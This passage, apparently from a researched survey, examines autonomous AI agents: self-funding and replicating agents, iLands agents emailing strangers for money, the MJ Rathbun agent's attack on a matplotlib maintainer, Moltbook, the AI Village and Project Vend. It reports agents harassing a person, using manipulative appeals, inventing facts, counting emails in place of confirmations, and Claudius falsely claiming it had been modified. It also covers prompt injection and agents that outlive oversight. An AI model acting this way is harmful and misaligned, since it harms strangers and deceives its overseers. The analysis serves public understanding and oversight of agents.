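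Trading programs known as snipers also exploited the agents. They watched the wallets that paid for new coins and bought up the initial supply the moment a coin appeared, before ordinary buyers could. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out generation 1, which must mean an early round of launches, since the original agent survived. The developers wrote a patch that spread the money over seven possible launches and kept the one the snipers had affected least. Legitimate buyers complained that this cheated them. A second patch made the agent start several coins, drop any with suspicious early buying, and announce the address only of one that looked clean.

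Hu and Rong describe the contest as an evolutionary arms race, but the developers designed the defences, which did not arise from random changes to the agents' settings. Hu and Rong acknowledge that the interventions made the experiment less pure, and that five generations did not produce open-ended evolution, the unending supply of new forms that researchers in artificial life hope for.

Adam and Eve began with identical code but responded differently when a developer proposed adding "community DNA" to their offspring. Adam's account rejected any human-interaction features, while Eve's welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to two weeks of different conversations stored in the agents' memories. They may be right, but as with Truth Terminal's supposed trigger, ruling out chance would take many runs with and without the memories.

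People played a large part in an experiment whose rules allowed only AI to create AI. Traders supplied the money, trolls taught an agent to repeat an insult by sending it the insult over and over, and the developers set the target, rewrote the launch procedure and kept a kill switch. X also limited each account to 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number from users of its developer tools, and in April 2025 adopted a policy that let it suspend bots it considered manipulative.

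The study includes no accounts for any agent, so it cannot show whether the coins paid for the computing. The survivor's wallet suggests that it was not short of money, but that money came from people betting on its coin, not from selling anything useful. People who still held the thirteen dead agents' coins at the end probably lost most of what they had paid, though Hu and Rong did not measure the losses.

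### Levels of independence

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues outlined what an agent would need to operate without a sponsor. They described four levels leading to a self-sovereign agent, one that pays for, moves and adapts itself without continuing human help.

| Level | What the agent can do | How someone can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts, computing and money from a sponsor | Shut down the program or revoke its credentials |
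| 2. Self-funded | Hold money, buy services and cover its costs | Shut down its server or a key account, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replicating | Start copies on new machines and pass on its keys, rules and memory | Remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its methods, tools and code when conditions change | No single party can easily do so |

The scale ranks agents by money and copies. The agent tee_hee_he was at level 1 because other people supplied its machine and model. It was unusual because its sponsors could not post in its name for a week, which the scale does not measure.

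An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period is at least equal to its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are the costs of inference (running the model), outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and work the agent has to repeat after a failure.

Qu and colleagues provide two figures that allow a rough estimate of an agent's weekly surplus. A developer named Benavides reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported that its M2.5 model could run for about $1 an hour in some configurations. At that rate, continuous inference for a 168-hour week would cost $168, leaving about $32 for everything else. If the agent had to repeat a fifth of its work, inference would cost about $202 and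 use up all its earnings.

The two figures come from different systems, so together they do not show that any agent broke even. Nobody has reported what Benavides's agent cost to run, or whether an agent using MiniMax's model could have earned $200. The blog income also covers only one week and came through a platform that could have stopped paying. But an agent that writes blog posts does not need to run all night. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent could survive by working only occasionally, or in one profitable niche.

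An agent with irregular income can meet the condition on average and still go bankrupt, so it also needs savings. Suppose an agent has costs of $168 a week and $50 in reserve, and earns $400 in half of all weeks and nothing in the others. Its average income of $200 a week meets the condition, but it has a 50% chance of going bankrupt in the first week.

For level 3, Qu and colleagues add a persistence condition that new copies must start faster than other people take copies down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). A family of copies that meets this condition can still die out by chance. If each copy starts new ones at an average rate of three a month and hosts close each copy at a rate of two a month, a standard model of births and deaths gives a family that begins with one copy a two-in-three chance of dying out. This is because the first copy may well be closed before it reproduces. For a family that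 begins with ten, the chance is less than 2%.

That model assumes hosts find the copies one at a time. If all the copies call the same model provider or keep their money in one wallet, a single decision can stop them all, however fast they multiply. Each new copy also has to earn enough to cover its own costs, or it drains the others' funds. Spore.fun's agents failed for a similar reason, since they multiplied while speculators were buying and died out when the buying stopped.

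### Automaton and other attempts to break even

Automaton, which Sigil's company Conway Research released in February 2026, implements the break-even condition as a set of survival tiers. An Automaton with enough money uses a leading model and acts often. When its balance runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, acts less often and drops inessential tasks. In the critical tier, it keeps model calls to a minimum while it looks for any source of income, and it stops if its balance reaches zero.

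The lower tiers make an agent's money last longer. An agent with $24 left will last a day if it spends $1 an hour and ten days if it spends ten cents an hour. But a cheaper model will probably also be worse at earning, so an agent that drops a tier may find it hard to earn enough to move back up. The design also puts the most pressure on the agent to find money when it is running on its weakest model. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent optimising for revenue may discover that spam or fraud pays better than legitimate work, even if its developer never intended that.

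By default, an Automaton buys its server and its model calls from Conway's cloud service. It can start and fund copies of itself, but copies that rent from one company depend on that company's willingness to serve them. An Automaton that covered all its costs would therefore be at level 2, unless its operator moved it elsewhere.

The code shows what an Automaton does when it runs short of money, but not whether one has ever covered its own costs. Reports from similar experiments are discouraging. The developer of a service that gives each agent a machine, a wallet and a public budget wrote on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new software, that 13 of its first 23 agents were "dead". One agent had spent $11 a day on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week. Another had built 35 browser games to try to earn money.

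*79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, a blog post by samiopenlife written in an agent's voice, gives the clearest set of figures. Over 79 days, the agent spent its budget of $30 a day, $2,370 in total, and earned $50, about 2% of its costs. The blogging site dev.to banned it after about a month of regular posts, and Zenn, a Japanese equivalent, suspended it. It lost every bid on one marketplace for agents and found no work on another. These are the blog's own figures, but there is little reason to invent such a poor result. The agent's server and model kept working throughout, but it lost access to places where it might have found readers and customers, and it could not replace them.

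Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which leading agents produced acceptable work 2.5% of the time. Newer models would presumably score higher, but better work would not have helped much on a site that had banned the agent or a marketplace with no jobs.

### The agents that begged for $20

In September 2026, journalists and academics complained that AI agents were emailing them to ask for work or money. The agents came from iLands, a platform where people create agents with names, personalities and memories. According to iLands (2026), a company called PawLogic launched it on 26 July. Its founder is Kaixin Tang. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) concluded that Tang appeared to be a real person who had worked at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, could not verify Tang's identity.

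Users and the company shared responsibility for these agents. Users set them up, but the company ran the platform, and the emails came from its domain. The company also designed the economy that made the agents look for money. Every action uses up "tokens", which are iLands' own unit of account, not the pieces of text that models process. In a statement reproduced by Smith (2026), the freelance journalist who writes Tedium, Tang said that 1,000 tokens stood for about $1 of computing. New agents started with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spent an average of about 230 a day, a rate at which the starting balance lasts two to six weeks.

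One agent, Yun, wrote to Futurism that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 and that its service had received no orders in 26 days. It called looking for work "a survival mechanic for me". *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists other offers, including a fact-check for $20, descriptions of street-view images, and an explanation of what an AI agent is. One agent offered, for a fee, to watch surveillance cameras that cities had left exposed on the internet and report what happened. If it really was watching them, the surveillance was a more serious problem than the unwanted email.

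The agents were in much less danger than the emails implied. An agent with no tokens enters "Deep Rest", which Tang described as recoverable. Of more than 27,000 agents, 173 were in that state, and the company was covering much of the computing cost. At the average rate of spending, $20 would have kept Yun running for 87 days.

It is harder to say whom the agents deceived. The emails to Futurism were labelled in the subject line as coming from an AI agent. Yun's profile picture looked like a child of about ten or twelve. Tangermann reasonably found this manipulative, but the email he quotes does not fully support the headline's claim that agents were "pretending to be children". He reports that Cameron Berg, an AI alignment researcher, called a message suggesting that a welfare researcher ought to pay an agent for honest work "the first manipulative email I've gotten from an AI". None of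 the journalists found anyone who had paid because they mistook an agent for a human. The misleading part was the appeal to need, and its targets included people who study whether AI systems can suffer and who might feel obliged to respond.

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness and welfare, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails in a week, most of them asking for money in some way. Tang apologised and said that the company had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind them. That may well be true, because forty agents that all needed money could each have searched for people interested in AI welfare and sent Sebo one polite email. An owner who read every message before it went out might still have approved them all.

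Only the company could see the total, and it had given thousands of agents a budget that ran down and a way to email strangers. It was responsible for the emails whether or not it ordered them. Smith had complained that the messages broke the US law on commercial email, which requires a way to opt out. iLands then added an unsubscribe link, and Tang said the company was still reviewing limits on how often agents could write and how many could contact the same person.

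There are few figures for what the agents earned. By 23 October 2026, iLands was listing 77,508 active agents and advertising some of its successes. One agent had licensed the rights to two songs for $100, and another had won a $105 contract to make a business easier to find online. A history of a railway tunnel and a bass line had each brought in $25, and somebody had paid $20 for a game adventure priced at $13. These payments total $275. iLands also mentions a paid commission from the philosopher Henry Shevlin but doesn't give the amount.

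At 23 cents a day, a single $25 sale covers an agent's average costs for more than three months, so an individual agent can break even with very little work. But if average spending had not changed since September, all 77,508 agents together would have used almost $18,000 of computing a day and needed about 700 sales of $25 a day to pay for it. The company's showcase does not include every sale, but Koebler found that the agents often wrote in their emails that they were not making any money. On Qu and colleagues' scale, they were at level 1, with a company as sponsor.

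Agents with no known connection to iLands have written similar letters. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces an email whose sender introduced itself as an autonomous copy of Claude that had been given a server, a wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. The agent's rules forbade it to forge documents or use its operator's identity.

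### Whether a wallet makes an agent independent

These experiments mostly support the objection from Allen and colleagues that having a wallet does not make an agent independent. tee_hee_he had sole control of a wallet but depended on one computer that its developers could unplug. The iLands agents had balances to spend, but most of them kept running only because a company subsidized them.

Developers also have reasons to hold on to the money. Qu and colleagues describe three ways for a family of agents to organise its finances. Each copy can have its own wallet, all copies can share one with the developer, or each can keep a private wallet and pay the developer a share of its surplus. They expect the last two, which pay the developer, to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer can withdraw the funds the copies need to keep running.

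The reply to the objection, as Qu and colleagues point out, is that an agent able to buy its own computing could keep running after its operator had lost interest or disappeared. Hu and Fangting (2026) develop the idea in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design. They write that an agent that lives on a blockchain cannot die, only go bankrupt, and that anyone who adds money can revive it decades later. They call an agent whose owner has died or lost the keys feral, by analogy with domestic animals that have gone wild.

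Their remedy is a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, under which every such agent must have a human owner and a named heir. They then imagine ways to break it. Criminals forge a death certificate to steal a living person's agents. The designers add more checks that people are alive and human, but each check makes a false identity more valuable. In the end, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks for it, registers an invented human as its heir, and so inherits itself.

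This is a weak forecast because Hu and Fangting chose every move, with help from language models. They also present Spore.fun as proof that the starting point is real, although its developers had a kill switch and nearly all of its agents died within months. But the basic worry applies even if an agent earns nothing. At $1 an hour, the $114,072 in the surviving Spore.fun agent's wallet would pay for 13 years of inference, if the agent could spend it at face value. An owner could fund such an agent, forget about it and leave it replying to strangers for a long time.

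Such an owner would leave behind an agent that is unattended but not independent, since it would still need a host, a model and a platform that accepted it. Over several years, companies withdraw old models, change their interfaces and ask for new verification. Samiopenlife's agent lost all five of its outlets within 40 days. Most abandoned agents would probably break down long before their money ran out, but a few might keep running with nobody reading the complaints about them.

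Outsiders would have some ways to intervene. Hu and Fangting note that the companies that issue stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money) can freeze the coins in an agent's wallet, even though nobody can disable the wallet itself. Services the agent uses can refuse to deal with it. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law should let courts seize an agent's funds and should still hold the people who deployed it or profited from it liable.

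A simpler precaution would be for the owner to program the agent in advance to shut down unless a person renews it every month. It would then run for at most a month after the last renewal, and remote attestation could prove to outsiders that the rule is in the code. This would not help against someone who wanted an unstoppable agent, since they would leave the rule out.

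## OpenClaw agents in public: the MJ Rathbun case and Moltbook

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same framework as Lobstar Wilde, and its anonymous operator had told it to deal with people by itself. During the same weeks, tens of thousands of agents posted on Moltbook, a social network built for them. In both cases, people disagreed about how much of the writing a human had prompted. Both cases also left public, timestamped logs that outsiders could compare with the operators' accounts.

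### What OpenClaw added

Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under an earlier name, which he changed after Anthropic objected. A user installs it on a home computer or a rented machine, gives it accounts and connects a model from any provider. An OpenClaw agent resumes work on a schedule, so it can keep acting for weeks while its operator does something else, whereas Auto-GPT stopped when it finished or the user closed it.

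*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a study of agents' writing, describes the plain text files that make this possible. HEARTBEAT.md wakes the agent on its schedule. SOUL.md describes its personality, IDENTITY.md describes how it presents itself, and MEMORY.md contains a history that has been condensed, often by the agent itself. The program loads SOUL.md into the prompt each time the agent wakes, so anyone who can write a paragraph of English can give an agent a character and a job.

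The agent can edit these files too. The default SOUL.md contains the line "You're becoming someone" and an invitation for the model to update the file as it learns who it is. If, after an argument, the model adds a line about never backing down, every later session begins with that line in the prompt. This makes combative replies more likely, and those may lead to further edits. Lewis notes that a stranger could also use prompt injection to get an agent to rewrite its SOUL.md.

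### The rejected code and the attack

On the evening of Tuesday 10 February, MJ Rathbun began about 59 hours of continuous activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. During that time, it proposed a change meant to speed up matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change.

In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for rejecting the agent's change. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, to limit the work for its volunteers. He had also set this task aside as practice for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running the code, so they would not have accepted it from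 anyone.

Eight hours into the run, early on Wednesday, the agent published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog attacking Shambaugh personally. The post mixed research about him with invented details and tried to shame him into accepting the code. The agent published an apology before the run ended on Friday morning, but the attack stayed online. After apologizing, the agent continued to offer code to other projects.

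The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. According to the statement, which The Shamblog reproduces, MJ Rathbun was a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to set up its own scheduled reminders to look for projects, submit code, answer comments and write a blog. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

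The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. The published statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say", which appears to contradict this, but the surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing. After people reacted badly, the operator told the agent only that it "should act more professional". The statement does not explain why the operator left the agent running for almost another week.

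Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. The account was inactive by 19 February. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt. Nobody had publicly identified the operator by mid-2026.

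### Whether the operator steered it

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its operator's instruction or approval. He estimates a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI or prompted a chatbot by hand to produce it.

The activity log is good evidence against a human impostor. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's history from GitHub. The Shamblog reports that the account was active at regular intervals throughout the 59 hours, day and night, which one person could hardly have managed. The agent also published posts of about 1,000 words too close together for anyone to have researched and typed them by hand.

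The log is much less useful for determining whether the operator ordered the attack. The operator could have sent a one-line instruction to retaliate at any time, and GitHub would have recorded only what the agent did next. Much of Shambaugh's evidence that the attack was unprompted, including its speed and the AI-sounding prose, would look the same if the operator had asked for it.

A few of his other points are evidence against an order from the operator. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator wanted to cause trouble. There was little reason to expect the post to go viral, and it stayed up after the apology as though nobody was looking after the blog. But an operator who gave one order out of curiosity and then watched would have left much the same record. A reader of Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the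 agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

The operator published what was supposedly the agent's SOUL.md. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God", tells it not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you", and tells it to support free speech. Its "only real rule" prohibits obnoxious behaviour and leaking private information, and allows everything else. The file contains no order to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. But an agent with these instructions could easily treat a rejection for being an AI as bullying, so if the file is genuine, an unprompted attack is quite plausible.

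It is unclear who wrote the most important lines. Misspellings such as "Your a scientific programming God" suggest a person wrote them, while other parts of the file read like AI writing. The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote several lines and the agent added or changed others. The agent's blog had a copy that matched except for the last few lines, which were missing, but the operator could also post to that blog, so the match is not independent confirmation.

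A rejection can also lead to a milder public complaint, as it did with another agent, Tom. Lewis reports that Wikipedia blocked Tom from editing. In March 2026, Tom's blog carried a complaint that editors had asked whether a human was behind the agent. The passages Lewis quotes object to Wikipedia's policy and do not name any editor. How much Tom's operator steered the post is also unknown.

Rathbun most likely still attacked without being prompted, but putting the probability as high as 75% depends heavily on trusting the operator's account. The operator's admissions, such as having told the agent to respond without asking, deserve more trust than the denials, as with Andy Ayrey.

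The operator's messages, earlier versions of SOUL.md and the prompts sent to the model could have settled the question. The messages and earlier versions were probably on the machines the operator deleted. Model providers may have kept some of the prompts, but the operator had switched between models from several companies, so no company would have had a complete record. The operator did not name the models in the statement.

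That arrangement also made the agent harder to stop through its models, since each company could refuse or cut off only its own part of the work. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog reported that people had tried to stop it by filling its GitHub pages with a phrase that makes Claude models refuse to continue. The phrase could have worked only while the agent was using Claude.

Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy doesn't change much for the public, because targeted harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. One of his readers disagreed, saying the uncertainty lets people pass off deliberate behaviour as an innocent error. The reader is right about blame, since ordering an attack is worse than carelessly allowing one. But on either account, the operator could have taken the post down in minutes and didn't.

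### The damage to Shambaugh

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked to its blog rather than to his account of events or the GitHub discussion. He spent hours that day writing a reply. He was unusually well prepared, since he already knew the author was an AI agent and had removed his personal information from data brokers' files. Someone less familiar with agents might have feared an obsessive stranger was after them. The maintainers also had to spend time on a submission their rules were meant to prevent.

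The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the attack containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. He guessed that someone had asked a chatbot for quotes and that it had made them up because his site blocks AI programs. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations, and its reporter apologised. This second harm happened because a journalist failed to check the output of a different AI tool, and MJ Rathbun did not directly cause it.

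Within two hours of the story spreading on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, somebody created a memecoin called RATHBUN. Shambaugh thinks opportunists were more likely responsible than the operator. Entry 1373 of the AI Incident Database describes the post as "allegedly" published by the agent, since the operator's role in it is unproven.

### Moltbook's agents and their owners

According to the operator, MJ Rathbun spent some time on Moltbook early on. Matt Schlicht launched the site on 28 January 2026, and his OpenClaw agent supposedly wrote its code. Like Reddit, it has communities for different topics, but only agents are meant to post. Each agent receives an instruction file that sets how often it should visit and lists suggested subjects, such as something it has helped its user with. Within days, screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion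 called Crustafarianism and denouncing humanity had spread worldwide. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

Moltbook soon claimed 1.5 million agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, found only 17,000 human owners in the site's database, an average of 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple program, and humans could post as agents.

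Moltbook's homepage later displayed a count of more than 2.8 million agents, according to a screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Far fewer did anything visible. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) counted 175,036 agents in the first 61 days, and *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) found 181,585 that had posted or commented by 15 June. The two studies collected their data separately, but the small difference suggests that very few new agents became active after March. The homepage's count of registrations was roughly fifteen times the number of active agents.

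Wiz discovered all this because Moltbook had left its database open. Within minutes, Wiz researchers found a key in the website's code that let anyone read and change the data. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders could read thousands of private messages and over 35,000 email addresses, and obtain the access keys of all 1.5 million registered agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* reported that an intruder could take over any account or add malicious instructions to posts that agents would then read. Moltbook fixed the flaw and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Meta bought the site in March 2026.

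*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found that agents also leaked secrets themselves by publishing passwords, access keys and the recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone who copies a recovery phrase can take the money in the wallet, but the study does not report whether anyone did.

### Who wrote the posts

Ayan examined 2.19 million Moltbook posts and found that 62.8% were short commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. Outside developers devised the token system, and operators set up their agents to take part. An agent claimed tokens by posting a line of code, and a separate website kept count. On 9 February, the busiest day, these commands made up 96% of all posts. Agents could post them without a person approving each one, but repeating a fixed command shows very little independence.

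That leaves about 816,000 posts in ordinary language. Wiz's finding shows that people could have written them, but not how often they did. The best-known attempt to measure this is *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). Li reasoned that an agent waking on a schedule posts at regular intervals, and that human prompting makes the intervals irregular.

Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 4.5 and 3.5 hours give a value of about 0.1. Gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours have the same average but give about 1.4. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans.

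By this measure, 15.3% of agents were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were in between. These figures cover only the 9,838 of 55,932 agents that had at least five posts. Shambaugh, citing the study, says that humans masquerading as bots produced an estimated 54% of Moltbook's activity. But Li's figure is a share of agents, not of activity, and "influenced" includes agents whose owners occasionally told them to post.

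The method can also misclassify agents that acted without human influence. Lewis points out that an agent may break its schedule because somebody mentioned it, its owner's laptop was off or it had used up its budget for model calls. One long interruption is enough to cause an error, since an agent with nine gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours scores 1.5, well inside the human-influenced range. Li reports that Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours after the security breach. If the calculation counted that outage as a gap between posts, many otherwise regular agents would have looked human-influenced.

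Li had no sample of posts whose authorship was known, and relied on the shutdown as the main check. Li writes in one place that human-influenced agents returned first, and in another that scheduled agents resumed before people did. Because owners had to reconnect every agent, an early return may only show that an owner was paying attention. The shutdown's dates are also doubtful. It supposedly lasted until 3 February, but Li counts 101 comments from a group of suspected spam accounts on 2 February, and Lewis quotes a post from that day.

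Li is more convincing about particular viral stories. Other researchers had already found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Li examined six themes that attracted press attention, including consciousness and Crustafarianism, and found that none began with an agent that posted at clearly regular intervals.

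Even here, irregular timing does not prove that a person wrote the words. Li traces the talk of consciousness to a 28 January post about error correction, which seems to be by an agent called Dominus. Lewis found that Dominus posted two comments 0.43 seconds apart that night, and the second was 601 characters long. Software must have posted them, though a person may have chosen the subject.

Very fast posting is stronger evidence of automation than posting at regular intervals, but it does not prove that an agent was choosing what to do. Li found that four accounts produced about 32% of the comments in the sample, nearly all on 5 February. The accounts often commented on the same posts within seconds of one another. One person running a spam program could have produced that pattern.

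The time of day is also weak evidence of whether people triggered the posts. Brach and colleagues cite a study in which Moltbook activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and they take this as a sign that people often did. Shambaugh tried the same analysis on MJ Rathbun and concluded that the pattern mostly reflected when American users were active, because the agent was often responding to them. Moltbook's agents mostly answered one another, but many ran on computers that their owners switched off at night, which could also produce a daytime peak.

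Scheduled wake-ups probably produced many of the later posts. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that daily posts halved after Moltbook redesigned its heartbeat on 1 March. If people had been prompting most posts individually, changing the schedule should have had less effect.

Lewis gives an example of an idea spreading between agents without any sign that a person arranged it. On 29 January, an agent called AI-Noon, whose instructions included Islamic teachings, wrote about *isnad*, the chain of narrators that scholars use to authenticate sayings of the Prophet Muhammad, and described it as an early way of correcting errors in information. Another agent, eudaemon_0, soon borrowed the term to discuss whether agents could trust software from strangers. Other agents then used the word in more than 4,600 posts and comments. Agents that read and repeat one another's text could spread a malicious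 instruction just as easily.

Owners describe their agents as partly directed and partly independent. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners, and 50 had changed their agent's set-up. About two-thirds made changes at least weekly, and just over half had given the agent material of their own, such as writing or notes on their interests. The sample over-represents agents whose posts were unusually distinctive, so typical owners may have done less. As *Behind the Prompt* (2026) notes, Moltbook does not record whether a person drafted or edited a post, and outsiders cannot see the agents' instructions.

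These interventions are easy to miss even in a complete log. One owner told Lai and colleagues that he had set his agent to discuss the affordability of food, noticed that it was "always responding to the same stuff", and widened its subject to finance. A reader of the agent's posts would have seen only that it had started writing about a new topic.

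## Long runs supervised by research organisations

People studying MJ Rathbun and Moltbook had to infer from timestamps what part humans had played. An organisation that runs its own agents knows what its staff did and can publish it. Two projects have done so since early 2025. In the AI Village, models from competing companies share a group chat and pursue common goals. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had a model run a small shop. Andon Labs followed this in 2026 with a store and a café open to the public.

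### The AI Village

The nonprofit Sage has run the Village since April 2025 and publishes it on its AI Digest website. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access and a Google account. Staff post a new goal in the chat, usually once a week. After about 40 actions, the program prompts the agent to write notes on what to remember, and a new session begins with those notes in the prompt. Agents can lose information this way. For example, an agent that leaves its Twitter account out of the notes may never tweet again.

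The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that 19 models had worked on 16 goals by the end of that year. In 2026, Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* put the Village at 27 agents and eight hours a day.

The first agents raised $1,984 for charity and brought 23 people to a San Francisco park to hear a story the agents had written. Viewers, who could then post in the chat, helped with both. The organisers closed the chat to viewers midway through the next big goal, a contest to sell merchandise, which brought in about $200. Later agents gained 98 subscribers for a newsletter and recruited 39 of the 126 people they needed for a psychology experiment. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents left out the conditions that the experiment was supposed to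 compare.

Better models have not always produced better results. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) reports that a second fundraiser brought in only $510, mainly because the project's followers had been its main donors and there were now fewer of them. The agents did much of their promotion on sites for other agents. On one small blogging platform, a Claude Opus agent wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

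Many of the failures began with an invented fact that other agents repeated. OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist, the other agents treated it as real, and the group lost more than eight hours, or about four days at the Village's pace. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept missing the buttons it tried to click, attributed this to software bugs, and published a plea for help from a "trapped AI".

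In the autumn of 2025, four Claude agents tried to send outsiders about 300 emails promoting a puzzle game and a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of the emails contained false claims. The charity Heifer International had turned the tool down, but later emails described the tool as "validated" and in use around the world. Only a few dozen messages reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

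### The December emails

On 22 December 2025 the organisers asked the agents to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. An act was to count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to programmers, teachers and scientists, and counted the emails instead of the confirmations.

The exact number of messages is uncertain. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a summary written by a Claude model, says the agents sent hundreds. It also counts 157 "acts" by Christmas Day, which may include thanks to fellow agents, and mentions one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business. The summary is not entirely reliable. It places a complaint from Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, at 18:10 UTC on Christmas Day, but the agent's own record shows that it did not email him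 until 18:28.

Willison (2025) extracted that record from the Village's website for *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. It shows how Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. The agent found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email address. One session ended after the agent typed the address, the next after the subject line and a third after the body. Each time, the agent noted what remained to be done. It sent the email at 18:43, six minutes after the first note.

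Pike replied on Bluesky with a furious post about AI companies. Van Rossum wrote back "Stop." Dan Abramov, another developer, asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed why spamming people is not kindness.

On 26 December Binksmith, who co-created the Village, told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first, and added the rule to their prompt. About half an hour later he also ruled out code contributions and comments on GitHub. He told Willison that the organisers probably should have acted sooner, when the agents were emailing charities. The organisers have since required agents to submit the recipient and text of any message to a stranger before sending it, and staff approve the message only if it offers the recipient substantial value. Agents can still reply freely to people who write first.

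The new step restores some of the approval that Auto-GPT's continuous mode removed, but it depends on the agent following instructions. Willison pointed out that an agent with a browser could get around the first rule by registering a new email account elsewhere.

Willison mainly objected that no person had reviewed the emails before strangers received them. He thought the organisers had missed this in the autumn, when they focused on the false claims. The December episode supports his view, since even an accurate thank-you note enraged Pike. The organisers' wording also contributed, because they asked for as many acts as possible from agents that could reach people most easily by email.

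### Project Vend

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. It was instructed to make a profit, and it would be bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and also played the wholesaler, which the model was not told. The email tool could not send real email, so Claudius could not have bothered strangers as the Village's agents did.

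The shop lost money. Anthropic charts the shop's value but does not state the starting or final balance in the text. The steepest fall came when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than they had cost. It also turned down an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Staff repeatedly talked it into giving discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the employee discount, it announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

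On 31 March the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. When staff objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. It recovered after falsely claiming that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

By the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the business had spread to New York and London, and weeks with a loss had become rare. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, look up prices in a browser and collect payment before ordering. New instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and a separate agent handled custom clothing. A person still had to check every purchase.

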